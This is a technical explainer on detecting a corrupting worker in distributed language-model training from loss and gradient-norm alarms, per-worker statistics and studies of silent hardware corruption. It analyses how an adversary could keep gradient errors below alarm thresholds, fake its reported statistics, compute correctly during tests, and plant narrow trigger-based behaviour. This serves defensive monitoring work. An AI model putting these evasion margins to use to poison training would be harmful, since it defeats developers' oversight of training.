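# Detecting a corrupting worker from training telemetry and per-worker statistics

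## How a training run is monitored and where one worker's gradient enters

Developers train a large language model by feeding it text in large batches and slightly adjusting its weights after each batch. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine the model's output, and each adjustment is called a training step. A long run takes weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Hardware fails often enough at that scale that operators routinely restore a saved copy of the model, remove the faulty machine and continue. They also monitor a handful of logged numbers, most importantly the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

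Operators developed these habits to deal with accidents. The same logs and recovery steps might also work against sabotage, in which someone who controls one machine makes it contribute wrong values on purpose. The hard case is subtle corruption, where the wrong values stay within the normal variation of the logged signals. Whether anyone would notice depends first on where a single machine's work goes during a step, and on how much of it can still be told apart from the other machines' work when the software logs a number.

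### One data-parallel step

A worker, or rank, is one process that computes part of each training step, usually on one accelerator. Several workers usually share a server, called a node, and operators remove and replace whole nodes.

In the simplest arrangement, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes, every worker holds a complete copy of the model, called a data-parallel replica, and processes its own share of the batch. When a model is too large for one accelerator, a replica has to span several workers. *Checkmate* (2025) describes a common way to do this, in which engineers split the model into stages and replicate each stage across its own group of accelerators. Gradients from workers holding different pieces of the model cannot be compared directly, because they are for different weights.

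All replicas must start out identical, so in the implementation that PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026) documents, one process broadcasts its weights to all the others before training begins. Each replica then runs its share of the text through the model to obtain a loss (the forward pass) and works backwards from the loss to a gradient (the backward pass). The gradient has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Let $g_{t,i}$ be the gradient that replica $i$ computes at step $t$.

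Next comes the all-reduce, a communication step that averages the gradients of all $n$ replicas and gives every replica the same result:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{t,i}$$

*Pseudo-Asynchronous Local SGD* (2025) gives this formula for averaging any quantity across workers, including weights and optimizer state. Ordinary data-parallel training applies it to the gradient at every step, before updating the weights. Every replica starts from the same weights and applies the same average, so the replicas stay identical without needing to be compared.

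According to *Checkmate*, the all-reduce typically runs in two stages. The nodes split their gradients into chunks, exchange the chunks and add them up, then pass the finished chunks round until every node has the full sum. No machine ever holds all $n$ separate gradients. PyTorch then writes the average into the field from which the optimizer reads the gradient. This overwrites the worker's own gradient, so any measurement of it has to be taken first. Keeping all the originals would take a lot of storage, since each gradient is about as large as the model. Even in the small worked example in *The Life of a Token*, each of the eight workers takes part in an exchange of roughly 256 MB per update.

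After the average comes clipping, a safeguard against oversized updates. The software computes the length of the averaged gradient vector, which is the global gradient norm $\lVert \bar g_t \rVert$, and shrinks the vector if that length exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\tilde g_t = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \bar g_t \rVert}\right)\bar g_t$$

Clipping limits the length of the averaged gradient without changing its direction. Because it happens after averaging, it can't limit any individual worker's contribution. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that if one replica's values are so extreme that the norm becomes infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero. The clipped gradient is then zero everywhere, and every replica's work in that step is lost. They ran their experiments on a single GPU and argued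 the distributed case from the formula, but the arithmetic leaves little doubt.

The clipped gradient then goes to the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes. The usual choice is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of recent gradients and $v$ of their squares.

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\tilde g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\tilde g_t^{\,2}$$

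$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The factor $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant, pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the hats mark averages corrected for having started at zero. Because the step is divided by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, a weight whose gradients are usually large moves no faster than one whose gradients are usually small.

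A bad gradient persists in the optimizer's running averages. Altenbernd and colleagues used the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, with clipping at 1.0. With those $\beta$ values, any one gradient's share of $m$ halves about every 7 steps, and its share of $v$ about every 700. A single corrupted step therefore keeps affecting later updates, first through $m$ and then, more weakly but for much longer, through $v$.

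The software periodically saves a checkpoint from which the operators can restart. A useful checkpoint holds the two running averages as well as the weights. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM to Megatron Bridge Guide*, for users of its large-model training software, lists separate switches for leaving out the optimizer state or the state of the random number generators. It also lists two save intervals, one for permanent checkpoints and one for short-lived extra copies, and its example command saves every 1,000 steps. Any corruption that has reached the weights by the time of a save is included in the checkpoint.

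### The four signals

Four kinds of measurement are relevant to detecting a corrupting worker. The intervals in the table are defaults or common practice, and operators change them.

| Signal | Who computes it | Before or after averaging | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Each worker, on its own data; the logging code then combines the results | The logged figure comes after the workers' losses have gone into one number | Up to every step |
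| Global gradient norm | The workers jointly, from the averaged gradient | After the all-reduce, before clipping | Up to every step |
| Per-worker divergence | Each worker measures its own loss or gradient norm; a monitoring process compares them | Before | Only if the operator switches it on |
| Validation scores | The workers jointly, on text held out of training | After: the scores describe the shared weights | Often every 1,000 steps or so |

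Three of the four rows describe the group as a whole. NVIDIA's *bridge.training.utils.train_utils*, the reference page for the software's logging code, describes a gradient-norm function that works on gradients after the reduction across GPUs, and a main logging function that aggregates the losses and prints a single line from the last rank. AMD's *Logging and experiment tracking* gives one step as the default interval for writing to TensorBoard, a common dashboard program. With that default, an operator gets a new point on the curve at every step, and each point combines all the workers.

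MindSpore, a training framework, can log the loss and gradient norm of each worker's own small batches, but its *Training Metric Monitoring and Profiling* documentation lists both options as off by default. The documentation recommends them for tracing a loss spike, a sudden rise in training loss, to the layer or small batch that caused it. The values go only to the training log, so somebody still has to compare them across workers.

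Validation is less frequent. Under the defaults in NVIDIA's *Training Loop Configuration*, the software pauses every 1,000 steps and evaluates the model for 100 iterations on held-out data. NVIDIA's *bridge.training.config* marks those settings as deprecated and refers users to a separate validation configuration, so the schedule depends on the version and the operator. A corrupted gradient at step $t$ can change the global gradient norm at step $t$, but it cannot change the loss before step $t+1$, because the loss at step $t$ is computed before that gradient updates the weights. The corruption may not show up in a validation score until hundreds of steps later.

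Averaging makes one worker's corrupted gradient harder to detect. Suppose replica $j$ sends $g_{t,j}+\delta$ instead of $g_{t,j}$. The average then moves by $\delta/n$, and the global gradient norm changes by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert/n$. The average also varies normally because each replica sees different text. If those differences are independent and of typical size $\sigma$, this variation is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Relative to normal variation, the deviation is therefore $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ for the single worker but only $\lVert\delta\rVert/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$ in the average, which is 32 times smaller with 1,024 replicas. Real gradient noise is less regular than this, and the calculation covers only one step, but it shows roughly why a statistic taken before the all-reduce can reveal something that a global curve cannot.

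NVIDIA offers a periodic check, off by default, that compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights across data-parallel replicas. It catches a replica whose weights have drifted from the others, for instance because its hardware made an error while applying the update. It does not catch a corrupted gradient that entered through the average, because every replica applies the same wrong average and their weights still match. Altenbernd and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal that relied on checksums of weights and optimizer state.

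### Faults and adversaries

Silent data corruption (SDC) is the accidental version of the problem, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software treats the corrupted value as valid and carries it through the gradients into the weights, sometimes while the loss and other global signals look normal. It cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect training every one to two weeks. Error-correcting codes protect memory, but they don't protect against a chip that computes the wrong answer. Meta's account of hardware faults in its own data centres describes the result in synchronous training, where workers exchange corrupted values as if they were correct and the run appears to progress without improving.

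A malicious worker is one that an adversary controls and uses to send wrong values deliberately. An adversary who takes over a node usually controls all the workers on it. In the all-reduce, a malicious worker looks the same as a faulty one, because both add a wrong $g_{t,j}$ to the sum. Most of the measurements engineers have made are of faulty workers, and there are three reasons to be careful about applying them to malicious ones.

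A defective circuit flips bits regardless of what the model is learning, and the effect depends heavily on which bit it hits. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits one position at a time, only flips in the exponent, which sets a number's order of magnitude, had a measurable effect on the model's evaluation loss. Flips in the sign or the fine digits made no noticeable difference. Harmful faults in that experiment were therefore mostly errors of scale, which are easier to detect than other errors, but an adversary can choose other kinds.

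A faulty machine can have clean logs if nothing on it detected the error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traces missing database files at Facebook to one server whose system event logs and kernel logs were both clean. If that server had also reported statistics about its own output, they would very likely have reflected the bad output. A malicious worker, however, can send one gradient and report the norm of another, so its self-reported statistics are worth little unless other workers can recompute them from what it sent.

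Testing also works differently for faulty hardware than for an adversary. The Facebook engineers isolated their fault by repeating the calculation. On core 59 of that server's processor, the integer part of $1.1^{53}$ always came out as 0, while $1.1^{52}$ correctly gave 142. Repeatable errors like this let engineers pull a suspect machine and confirm the diagnosis. Hardware faults tend to be repeatable, but Meta warns that reproduction is not guaranteed, because these faults depend on the data, the electrical conditions and the temperature. Xia and colleagues deliberately studied transient errors, which do not persist into the next execution. Still, a faulty machine passes a test only by luck, so repeating the test under varied conditions improves the odds of catching it. An adversary who can recognise a test can make the worker compute correctly during it, so repeating that test does not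 help.

The corruption's effect on the model matters as much as who caused it. Corruption can make the model worse overall, so that it learns more slowly or settles at a higher loss than it should have. This costs the developer money, and it should eventually appear in the loss or the validation scores. Corruption can also change the model narrowly and leave average performance intact. For example, the model might write insecure code when a request contains a particular phrase, or give wrong answers on one subject and behave normally everywhere else.

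Average loss barely changes when corruption alters only a narrow behaviour. If one validation example in 100,000 touches that behaviour, and the corruption sharply raises the loss on those examples, from 2 to 10, the average rises by only 0.00008. When Xia and colleagues repeated fault-free training runs of two small models, the final loss varied by up to 0.000456 for one and 0.000389 for the other, around five times as much. The studies of hardware corruption did not test for narrow changes. Xia and colleagues judged harm by the deviation in loss, and Altenbernd and colleagues by the evaluation loss, the gradient norm, the size of certain internal attention values and the distance of the weights from a clean run. That distance showed that the weights had moved in every one of Altenbernd and colleagues' faulty runs, including many whose loss stayed normal. But measuring it requires a clean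 run of the same model, which nobody training at full scale has.

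## Setting alarms on training loss and the global gradient norm

Operators have no clean copy of a full-scale run to compare it with, so they compare the run with its own recent past. An alarm is a rule that makes the software send a message, skip the update or restart training from a checkpoint when the loss or the gradient norm rises far enough above its usual level. The threshold is hard to choose because a low one interrupts training over harmless noise and a high one lets damage through.

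The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trains open language models and releases its training logs. For the model in *K2-V2* (2025), the team built an alarm that covers the most recent $w$ steps and uses two thresholds on the loss $y$:

$$\min_{\text{last } w \text{ steps}} y > T_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\text{last } w \text{ steps}} y > T_{\max}$$

The alarm fires only when both conditions hold. A single normal step inside the window stops it from firing, which filters out brief spikes, and the higher threshold filters out periods when the loss is slightly raised but stable.

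The team reused this design for the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which has 375 billion parameters. Its loss was about 0.9, and the monitor restarted training if the loss exceeded 0.97 for ten steps in a row and 1.2 on at least one of them. A looser rule (five steps, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99) only sent a notification. The monitor checked the log every 30 minutes, so a corrupting worker could contribute to half an hour of updates before the monitor acted. The thresholds were also fixed loss values, which engineers have to retune whenever the normal loss changes. When the team changed the data mixture partway through the run, the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps on the new data, well above the 0.97 threshold.

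A score relative to recent history adapts by itself. When the K2 Team analysed its finished logs, it gave each step a robust z-score:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run, and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of the losses in that window from their rolling median. The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. The team counted any step with $z_t > 5$ as a loss spike.

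All recent Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, train with a skip-step optimizer, according to *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026). At each step, the optimizer in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer* compares the loss and gradient norm with their values over the last 128 steps, and skips the update if either is more than six standard deviations above its mean. The rule checks only for increases, so an unusually low gradient norm passes. A single outlier can also inflate the standard deviation, though it would hardly change a median-based measure of spread. One value 20 standard deviations above the mean roughly doubles the standard deviation, and therefore the threshold's distance from the mean, until that value leaves the window.

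### How far one replica can move the average

An error $d$ from one of $n$ replicas moves the average gradient only from $\bar g$ to $\bar g' = \bar g + d/n$. The effect on the logged norm depends on the direction of $d$ as well as its length:

$$\lVert \bar g'\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar g\rVert^2 + \frac{2}{n}\langle \bar g, d\rangle + \frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{n^2}$$

The middle term is zero when $d$ is perpendicular to the average gradient and largest when $d$ points the same way.

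As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose there are 1,024 replicas and the true gradient (the one that unlimited text would give) has length 1. Each replica computes its gradient from a small sample of text, which adds a noise vector of length 30. The noise vectors point in unrelated directions, so their average has length about $30/\sqrt{1{,}024} \approx 0.94$. In billions of dimensions, this remaining noise is almost exactly perpendicular to the true gradient, so the norm of the averaged gradient is about $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.94^2} \approx 1.37$.

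Suppose one replica adds an error of length 30, as large as its own noise. After averaging, the error has length $30/1024 \approx 0.029$. The norm rises by about 2% if the error is aligned with the average, falls by about 2% if it points the opposite way, and rises by about 0.02% if it is perpendicular. A random error is nearly perpendicular to the average in so many dimensions, so one of this size would raise the norm by about 0.02%.

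An adversary who controls a whole node may do better than this, depending on how model replicas are assigned to GPUs. When each GPU carries a complete replica, an eight-GPU node contributes eight of the 1,024 gradients, and eight identical errors would raise the norm by about 1.5% if perpendicular and 17% if aligned. In the largest K2-Horizon model, one replica spans all eight GPUs of a node, so a captured node contributes only one gradient.

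In published logs, the gradient norm varies far more than this. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives its distribution for a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 48 GPUs for 80,957 steps. After warm-up, the median was 0.128, the 95th percentile 0.226, the 99th percentile 0.383 and the maximum 6.88. One step in twenty therefore had a norm at least 77% above the median, and one in a hundred had a norm at least about three times the median. These figures include slow drift over nearly the whole run, so the spread within a 128-step window would be narrower. It would have to be dozens of times narrower for a 2% change to stand out, and thousands of times narrower for a 0.02% change.

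The loss is even less sensitive. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, an error $d$ from one replica changes the next loss by about $-\eta\langle G, d\rangle/n$, where $G$ is the true gradient. In the illustration, that is at most 3% of the improvement from a normal step. AdamW rescales each weight's update, so the 3% is only a rough guide, but the improvement is already tiny. In the second part of the largest K2-Horizon run, the loss fell from 1.01 at step 50,000 to 0.98 at step 240,000, or roughly 0.00000016 per step. A blip from 0.89 to 1.07 in that run scored about 15, which suggests that one unit of ordinary fluctuation was about 0.012. If the model had stopped learning for 1,000 steps, its loss would have been less than 0.0002 higher than expected.

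Even an error that every worker shares, which averaging does not dilute, can take a long time to show. In an earlier attempt at Donaghy and colleagues' run, a faulty attention routine returned zero gradient for one of attention's inputs on every GPU. The gradient norm started rising slowly only after about 25,000 steps, as another parameter grew to compensate.

### How often ordinary training sets off the alarm

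Loss spikes can come from the training data, without faulty hardware or an attacker. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports filtering out text that repeats the same short sequences many times because it can cause spikes.

The optimizer can also cause loss spikes. AdamW divides each step by the square root of $v$, its running average of squared gradients. When gradients stay small for a while, $v$ shrinks and the steps grow until training becomes unstable and the loss jumps. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces this sequence in a model of about 10 million parameters, where $v$ decayed steadily before each of seven spikes. Lowering $\beta_2$, which gives recent gradients more weight in $v$, made spikes less of a problem. The loss of a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens also spiked repeatedly under the default $\beta_2$ of 0.999.

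A low $\beta_2$ does not remove spikes at scale. The K2-Horizon models used 0.95, and the K2 Team still counted hundreds of spikes. An episode in this table starts when the robust z-score passes 5 and ends once the score has stayed below 2 for three steps. Discarded branches are stretches of training that engineers threw away when they went back to an earlier checkpoint.

| K2-Horizon model | Steps | Episodes on the path to the final model | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
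|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, first data mixture | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, second data mixture | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

If loss noise were normally distributed, a score above 5 would occur about once in 3.5 million steps. On the first part of the 375B run, it occurred about once every 2,500 steps, counting only the path that led to the final model. Half of those episodes lasted four steps or fewer, yet the median episode peaked at a score of about 17 and the largest at about 950. An operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on the run itself instead of calculating it from a textbook formula. The team counted spikes from the loss curve without sorting them by cause, so some may have come from faulty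 hardware. If so, the true false-alarm rate is somewhat lower, but an operator can't tell the two kinds of spike apart from the loss curve.

Tightening the alarm once training settles down is not reliable either. In *K2-V2*, the great majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, but in most of the K2-Horizon runs only about half did. The team suspects that more spikes came later because those runs kept the learning rate at its peak to the end.

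The gradient norm also gives little advance notice. The Olmo developers saw spikes more often in the gradient norm than in the loss, and found that the more dramatic ones often preceded loss spikes. On its 375B run, the K2 Team found that each additional standard deviation in the gradient norm during the preceding ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike (a factor of 1.9 on the first data mixture and 1.8 on the second). A higher norm 11 to 100 steps before had no measurable effect on the odds. The team thinks the late rise may be the beginning of the spike itself.

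Teams respond to spikes mostly according to how long they last. The K2-V2 team continued training through narrow spikes and rolled back only after wide ones, because they sometimes hurt the model's later performance. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, warns that wide spikes can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. Ling's training software skips the affected update and puts the same data back into a later batch, and if the spike persists it also lowers the learning rate. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had more than 20 loss spikes, according to *ZClip* (2025), and each time the team went back to a checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches.

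Clipping shortens large gradients without raising an alarm. It did so on 1.5% of steps under the first K2-Horizon data mixture, 0.5% under the second, and 0.16% of the steps after warm-up in the run by Donaghy and colleagues. Their software also skipped five updates whenever the norm exceeded 5, which happened twice. *ZClip* proposes a clipping threshold that adapts during the run, using a z-score from moving averages of recent gradient norms. These measures limit the harm a large error can do, whoever caused it. They also let training continue unattended, so an operator worried about sabotage should log each clipped or skipped step.

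### A detector for corrupted updates

Altenbernd and colleagues wanted an alarm specific to hardware corruption, and they first measured how frequent or prolonged faults must be to affect training. They trained a model of 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps while flipping one exponent bit during the backward pass. The evaluation loss was 4.30 ± 0.006 without faults, 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults at one step in ten, and 4.33 with faults at one step in a hundred. With faults at one step in a thousand, it was indistinguishable from the clean result. In a separate test, a single fault at step 500 had no visible effect if it lasted one step, but raised the final loss to 4.35 if it lasted nine.

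A useful alarm should therefore ignore the many faults that do nothing. The detector measures the change that the optimizer is about to make to the weights, because a strange gradient does harm only through that change. For each weight $p$ it takes AdamW's update without the weight-decay part:

$$U_{t,p} = \eta\,\frac{m_{t,p}}{\sqrt{v_{t,p}}+\epsilon}$$

AdamW already limits this quantity. However large one gradient entry is, it can add at most about $(1-0.9)/\sqrt{1-0.999} \approx 3.2$ learning rates to its weight's update in that step. The detector then finds the root-mean-square update within each group of parameters $P$ and keeps the largest:

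$$R_t = \max_{P}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}U_{t,p}^2}$$

In the fault experiments $R_t$ jumped immediately, while the loss rose gradually afterwards, formed a bump and settled slightly higher than before. The detector therefore tracks the jump between consecutive steps, $\Delta R_t = |R_t - R_{t-1}|$, and compares it with $\mu$, the average jump during the warm-up phase. It also tracks any increase in the gradient norm before clipping, $\Delta G_t = \max(0, \lVert \bar g_t\rVert - \lVert \bar g_{t-1}\rVert)$. The software flags a step when

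$$\Delta R_t > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

The sensitivity setting $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers settled on 0.05. At that value, if the gradient norm has risen by 1, the update size has to jump by more than 20 times its usual amount for the software to flag the step. If the norm has risen by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. The software also flags any step whose gradient norm is infinite or undefined.

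After a flag, the software computes the step again. Healthy hardware should give the same $\Delta R_t$ from the same data and weights, so a matching result suggests that the jump came from ordinary training. A faulty chip will probably give a different result the second time, because the work is distributed differently across its circuits. Ordinary spikes tend to recur. When the K2 Team restarted its 375B run from step 199,500 after a spike, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked at that step or within the next four.

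The main test used models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on a single GPU for 10,000 steps. About once every 100 steps, the researchers injected bit flips lasting one to five steps into two backward-pass operations where earlier tests had shown the most harm. The table gives evaluation loss, averaged over twelve random seeds for the smallest model, six for the middle one and three for the largest.

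| | 60M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults, no detector | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults, flagged steps recomputed | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Seconds per step without detector | 0.98 | 3.93 | 11.61 |
| Seconds per step with detector | 0.99 | 3.95 | 11.68 |

Recomputing the flagged steps brought the loss back to the clean value at every size and added about 1% to the time per step. Without the detector, the faulty runs finished about 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector raised no false alarms in fault-free runs.

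These are strong results for the faults that the researchers chose, but the test was easier than detecting faults on a real cluster. They switched fault injection off during the recomputation, so the recomputed result was always correct. They also chose bit positions with a large numerical effect. In their earlier survey of bit positions, the gradient norm was normally about 2, and the faults that raised it brought it to between 100 and $10^{19}$.

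These experiments all ran on one GPU, where no averaging across workers dilutes the fault. If one of 1,024 replicas sent a corrupted gradient of length 100, averaging would shrink the error to about 0.1. If that error were perpendicular to the correct averaged gradient, it would raise a norm of 2 by about 0.1%. Altenbernd and colleagues note that the same detector can run on each worker before averaging, but they did not test this.

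The factor $\sqrt{\Delta G_t}$ makes small errors harder to flag. An aligned error the size of the replica's own noise raises the norm in the illustration by 0.029. If the norm rose by only that much, the update size would have to jump by about 117 times its usual amount to be flagged, and by over 1,100 times for the perpendicular error. Normal step-to-step noise also changes $\Delta G_t$, so the real threshold varies, but the error contributes almost nothing to crossing it. The rule also depends on the absolute size of the gradient norm, which was about 2 in these experiments and 0.128 for the model by Donaghy and colleagues, so an operator would have to choose a new $\alpha$ for each model.

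Recomputing a step on the same machines exposes faulty hardware because the second result differs from the first. But a malicious worker can send the same wrong gradient both times, so the results match and the corrupted update looks like an ordinary spike.

### When the gradient norm becomes infinite

At the other extreme, one replica can make the norm infinite, so that the clipping factor falls to zero and every replica's work for that step is lost. This can happen even when every entry is finite, because the software squares each entry of the averaged gradient and adds up the squares before taking the root. A 32-bit number can't exceed about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so an entry above about $1.8\times10^{19}$ overflows when squared. Averaging over 1,024 replicas gives little protection, because the bad entry only has to be 1,024 times larger before averaging, which still fits in a 32-bit number.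 If an entry is itself infinite, the outcome is worse, because clipping multiplies it by zero. The result is undefined and spreads into the weights unless something stops the update.

When the gradient is all zeros, AdamW still moves the weights using its running averages. The average $m$ shrinks by a tenth and $v$ hardly changes, so the step is about 90% as large as the last one, in a direction set by older gradients. After ten consecutive steps like this, the updates would shrink to about 35% of their original size. Altenbernd and colleagues leave open how much harm these momentum-only steps do in sensitive parts of training. Switching clipping off doesn't solve the problem, because in their test without it, a single corrupted gradient made $v$ infinite, which drove the updates to zero and permanently stopped learning.

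This failure is serious but easy to notice, because the log shows an infinite norm. As written, OLMo-core's skip rule adds each new norm to its 128-step history even when it skips the step. After one infinite value, the mean of that history is infinite and its standard deviation is undefined, so the comparison would fail and the optimizer would keep skipping updates until the value dropped out of the history. Other parts of the training software may prevent this, but an operator who writes a similar rule should keep infinite and undefined values out of the history.

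### How large an error has to be

The illustrative run with 1,024 replicas gives a rough scale for the cases in between. The last column compares each change with the spread that Donaghy and colleagues published. The two models are different, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Error, relative to the replica's own noise | Averaged norm if perpendicular | Averaged norm if aligned | Compared with the published spread |
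|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | up 0.02% | up 2% | Well inside normal variation |
| 10 times | up 2% | up 21% | Below the 95th percentile |
| 100 times | 2.4 times normal | 3.1 times normal | Between the 95th percentile and just past the 99th |
| 1,000 times | 21 times normal | 22 times normal | Above nearly every step, but below the skip threshold of 5 |

A single corrupted step therefore starts to look unusual in the global norm when the error is around 100 times the replica's own noise. An alarm set at that level would also go off on about one ordinary step in every hundred. The error would have to be about 1,800 times the noise to trigger that run's skip rule. The alarm becomes proportionally more sensitive with fewer replicas, and at 48 replicas an aligned error about a twentieth as large shifts the average by the same amount.

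Flipped exponent bits often produce errors as large as those in the bottom rows, but an adversary can keep errors as small as those in the top rows.

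## Checking those alarms against known hardware corruption

Faulty hardware provides the best available test of these alarms because engineers can confirm afterwards that a particular chip computed wrong answers, then check the loss and gradient norm from that time.

There are two older figures for how often corruption occurs. The Gemini team estimated one event every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Those six were 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, according to Meta's table, which Herault reproduces in *Partial Detectors*. Meta's count includes only events that stopped the run and that someone then traced to corruption.

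*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours on GPUs that ByteDance checked during training. On 16,000 GPUs, that rate would mean about one incident every five days, compared with one every nine days for Meta's interruptions. But only three of ByteDance's incidents showed up as training failures, which would be about one a month at that scale.

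Testing chips before a run doesn't solve the problem, because many chips become faulty later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also studied ByteDance's GPUs, traced when each confirmed fault first appeared. Of these faults, 25% appeared in tests before deployment, another 25% within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after around a year of use.

### Training on machines with known faults

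In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests because of silent corruption with 15 healthy ones, and trained the same model on both nodes in each pair. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation, so all the healthy nodes gave bit-identical results and any difference on a faulty node came from its hardware.

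Three of the 15 faulty nodes made no errors inside the network in this test, while the worst got 2.9% of the values in the forward pass of attention wrong. Some wrong values were off by factors of hundreds or more. On some nodes, the errors came in bursts separated by long stretches without any.

Much less of this showed in the gradient. To isolate single steps, the researchers copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty node after every update. They then measured the largest error in the faulty gradient $g'_t$ relative to the correct gradient $g_t$:

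$$\max_t \frac{\lVert g'_t-g_t\rVert}{\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

The gradient error reached 5.1% on the worst node and 0.8% on the median node. Each node computed the whole gradient alone, so no healthy replicas diluted the error. Even so, a 5.1% error can change the gradient norm by at most 5.1%, far less than the norm's ordinary variation in the run by Donaghy and colleagues.

The researchers then stopped copying the weights and let the errors accumulate. Pretraining loss on the faulty nodes stayed nearly identical to the healthy loss, while their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy weights. One node made no errors before step 450, but then its weights drifted quickly too. Most nodes drifted at a similar rate, whether their errors were frequent or rare. Ma and colleagues infer that a hardware error mostly pushes the run onto a different path, and ordinary training dynamics then widen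 the gap. Distance from a clean run is therefore a poor measure of harm, even when a clean run is available for comparison.

The one serious failure occurred in fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a narrower task. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice question sets. Most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. These models' answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order.

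When fine-tuning on the CosmosQA question set, the loss spiked on three nodes. Two of the runs recovered because the spikes came midway through training. On the third node, the spike came near the end, and the finished model scored zero on the test. The healthy node's model scored 90.8%, and Mistral-7B scored 56.3% before fine-tuning. That third, faulty node produced normal models for two other question sets, MathQA and OpenbookQA.

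A loss alarm would probably have caught that spike, and restarting from a checkpoint would have set the run back only a little. Another node that persistently corrupted gradients was harder to notice because its loss never spiked in pretraining or fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues add that corruption may have been affecting the run for an unknown period before a spike appears.

The researchers acknowledge that their pretraining runs may have been too short, or their model too small, for spikes to appear. Their measurements also affected how often the faults occurred. One node rarely made errors when the researchers compared the output of every layer, but made them at every step when they compared only the gradients. They think the extra communication needed to compare every layer left the accelerators less busy, which made the faults rarer.

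### Small changes in loss and lasting damage

A fault that barely changes the loss can still do lasting damage. Xia and colleagues showed this by injecting faults into one type of computation at a time in two models of about 130 million parameters. At 1% of the steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values. They recorded the largest rise in loss above a fault-free run and the rise remaining at the final step.

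The important difference was within attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words affect the current one. The network computes a query for the current word and compares it with a key for each earlier word. A function called softmax converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is an average of the words' values under those weights:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

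Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of each key.

Faults in the values caused some of the largest immediate jumps in loss, but the jumps faded after clean updates. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first, but left the largest deviation at the end. These faults are hard to see because the attention weights add up to 1 however wrong a query is, so the output is still an average of ordinary values and has an ordinary size. But it averages the wrong words, and the model learns from the result. The pattern held when the researchers made faults ten times rarer, moved them to another layer or corrupted a fixed 1% of the values. Faults in the backward pass did similar damage almost wherever they occurred.

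Xia and colleagues also tested several alarms on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, each trained on six GPUs. They injected 813 faults between steps 1,221 and 2,035 and repeated a step without faults whenever an alarm fired. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in a fault-free run. Each sparse fault corrupted 10 values, and each dense fault corrupted 100,000.

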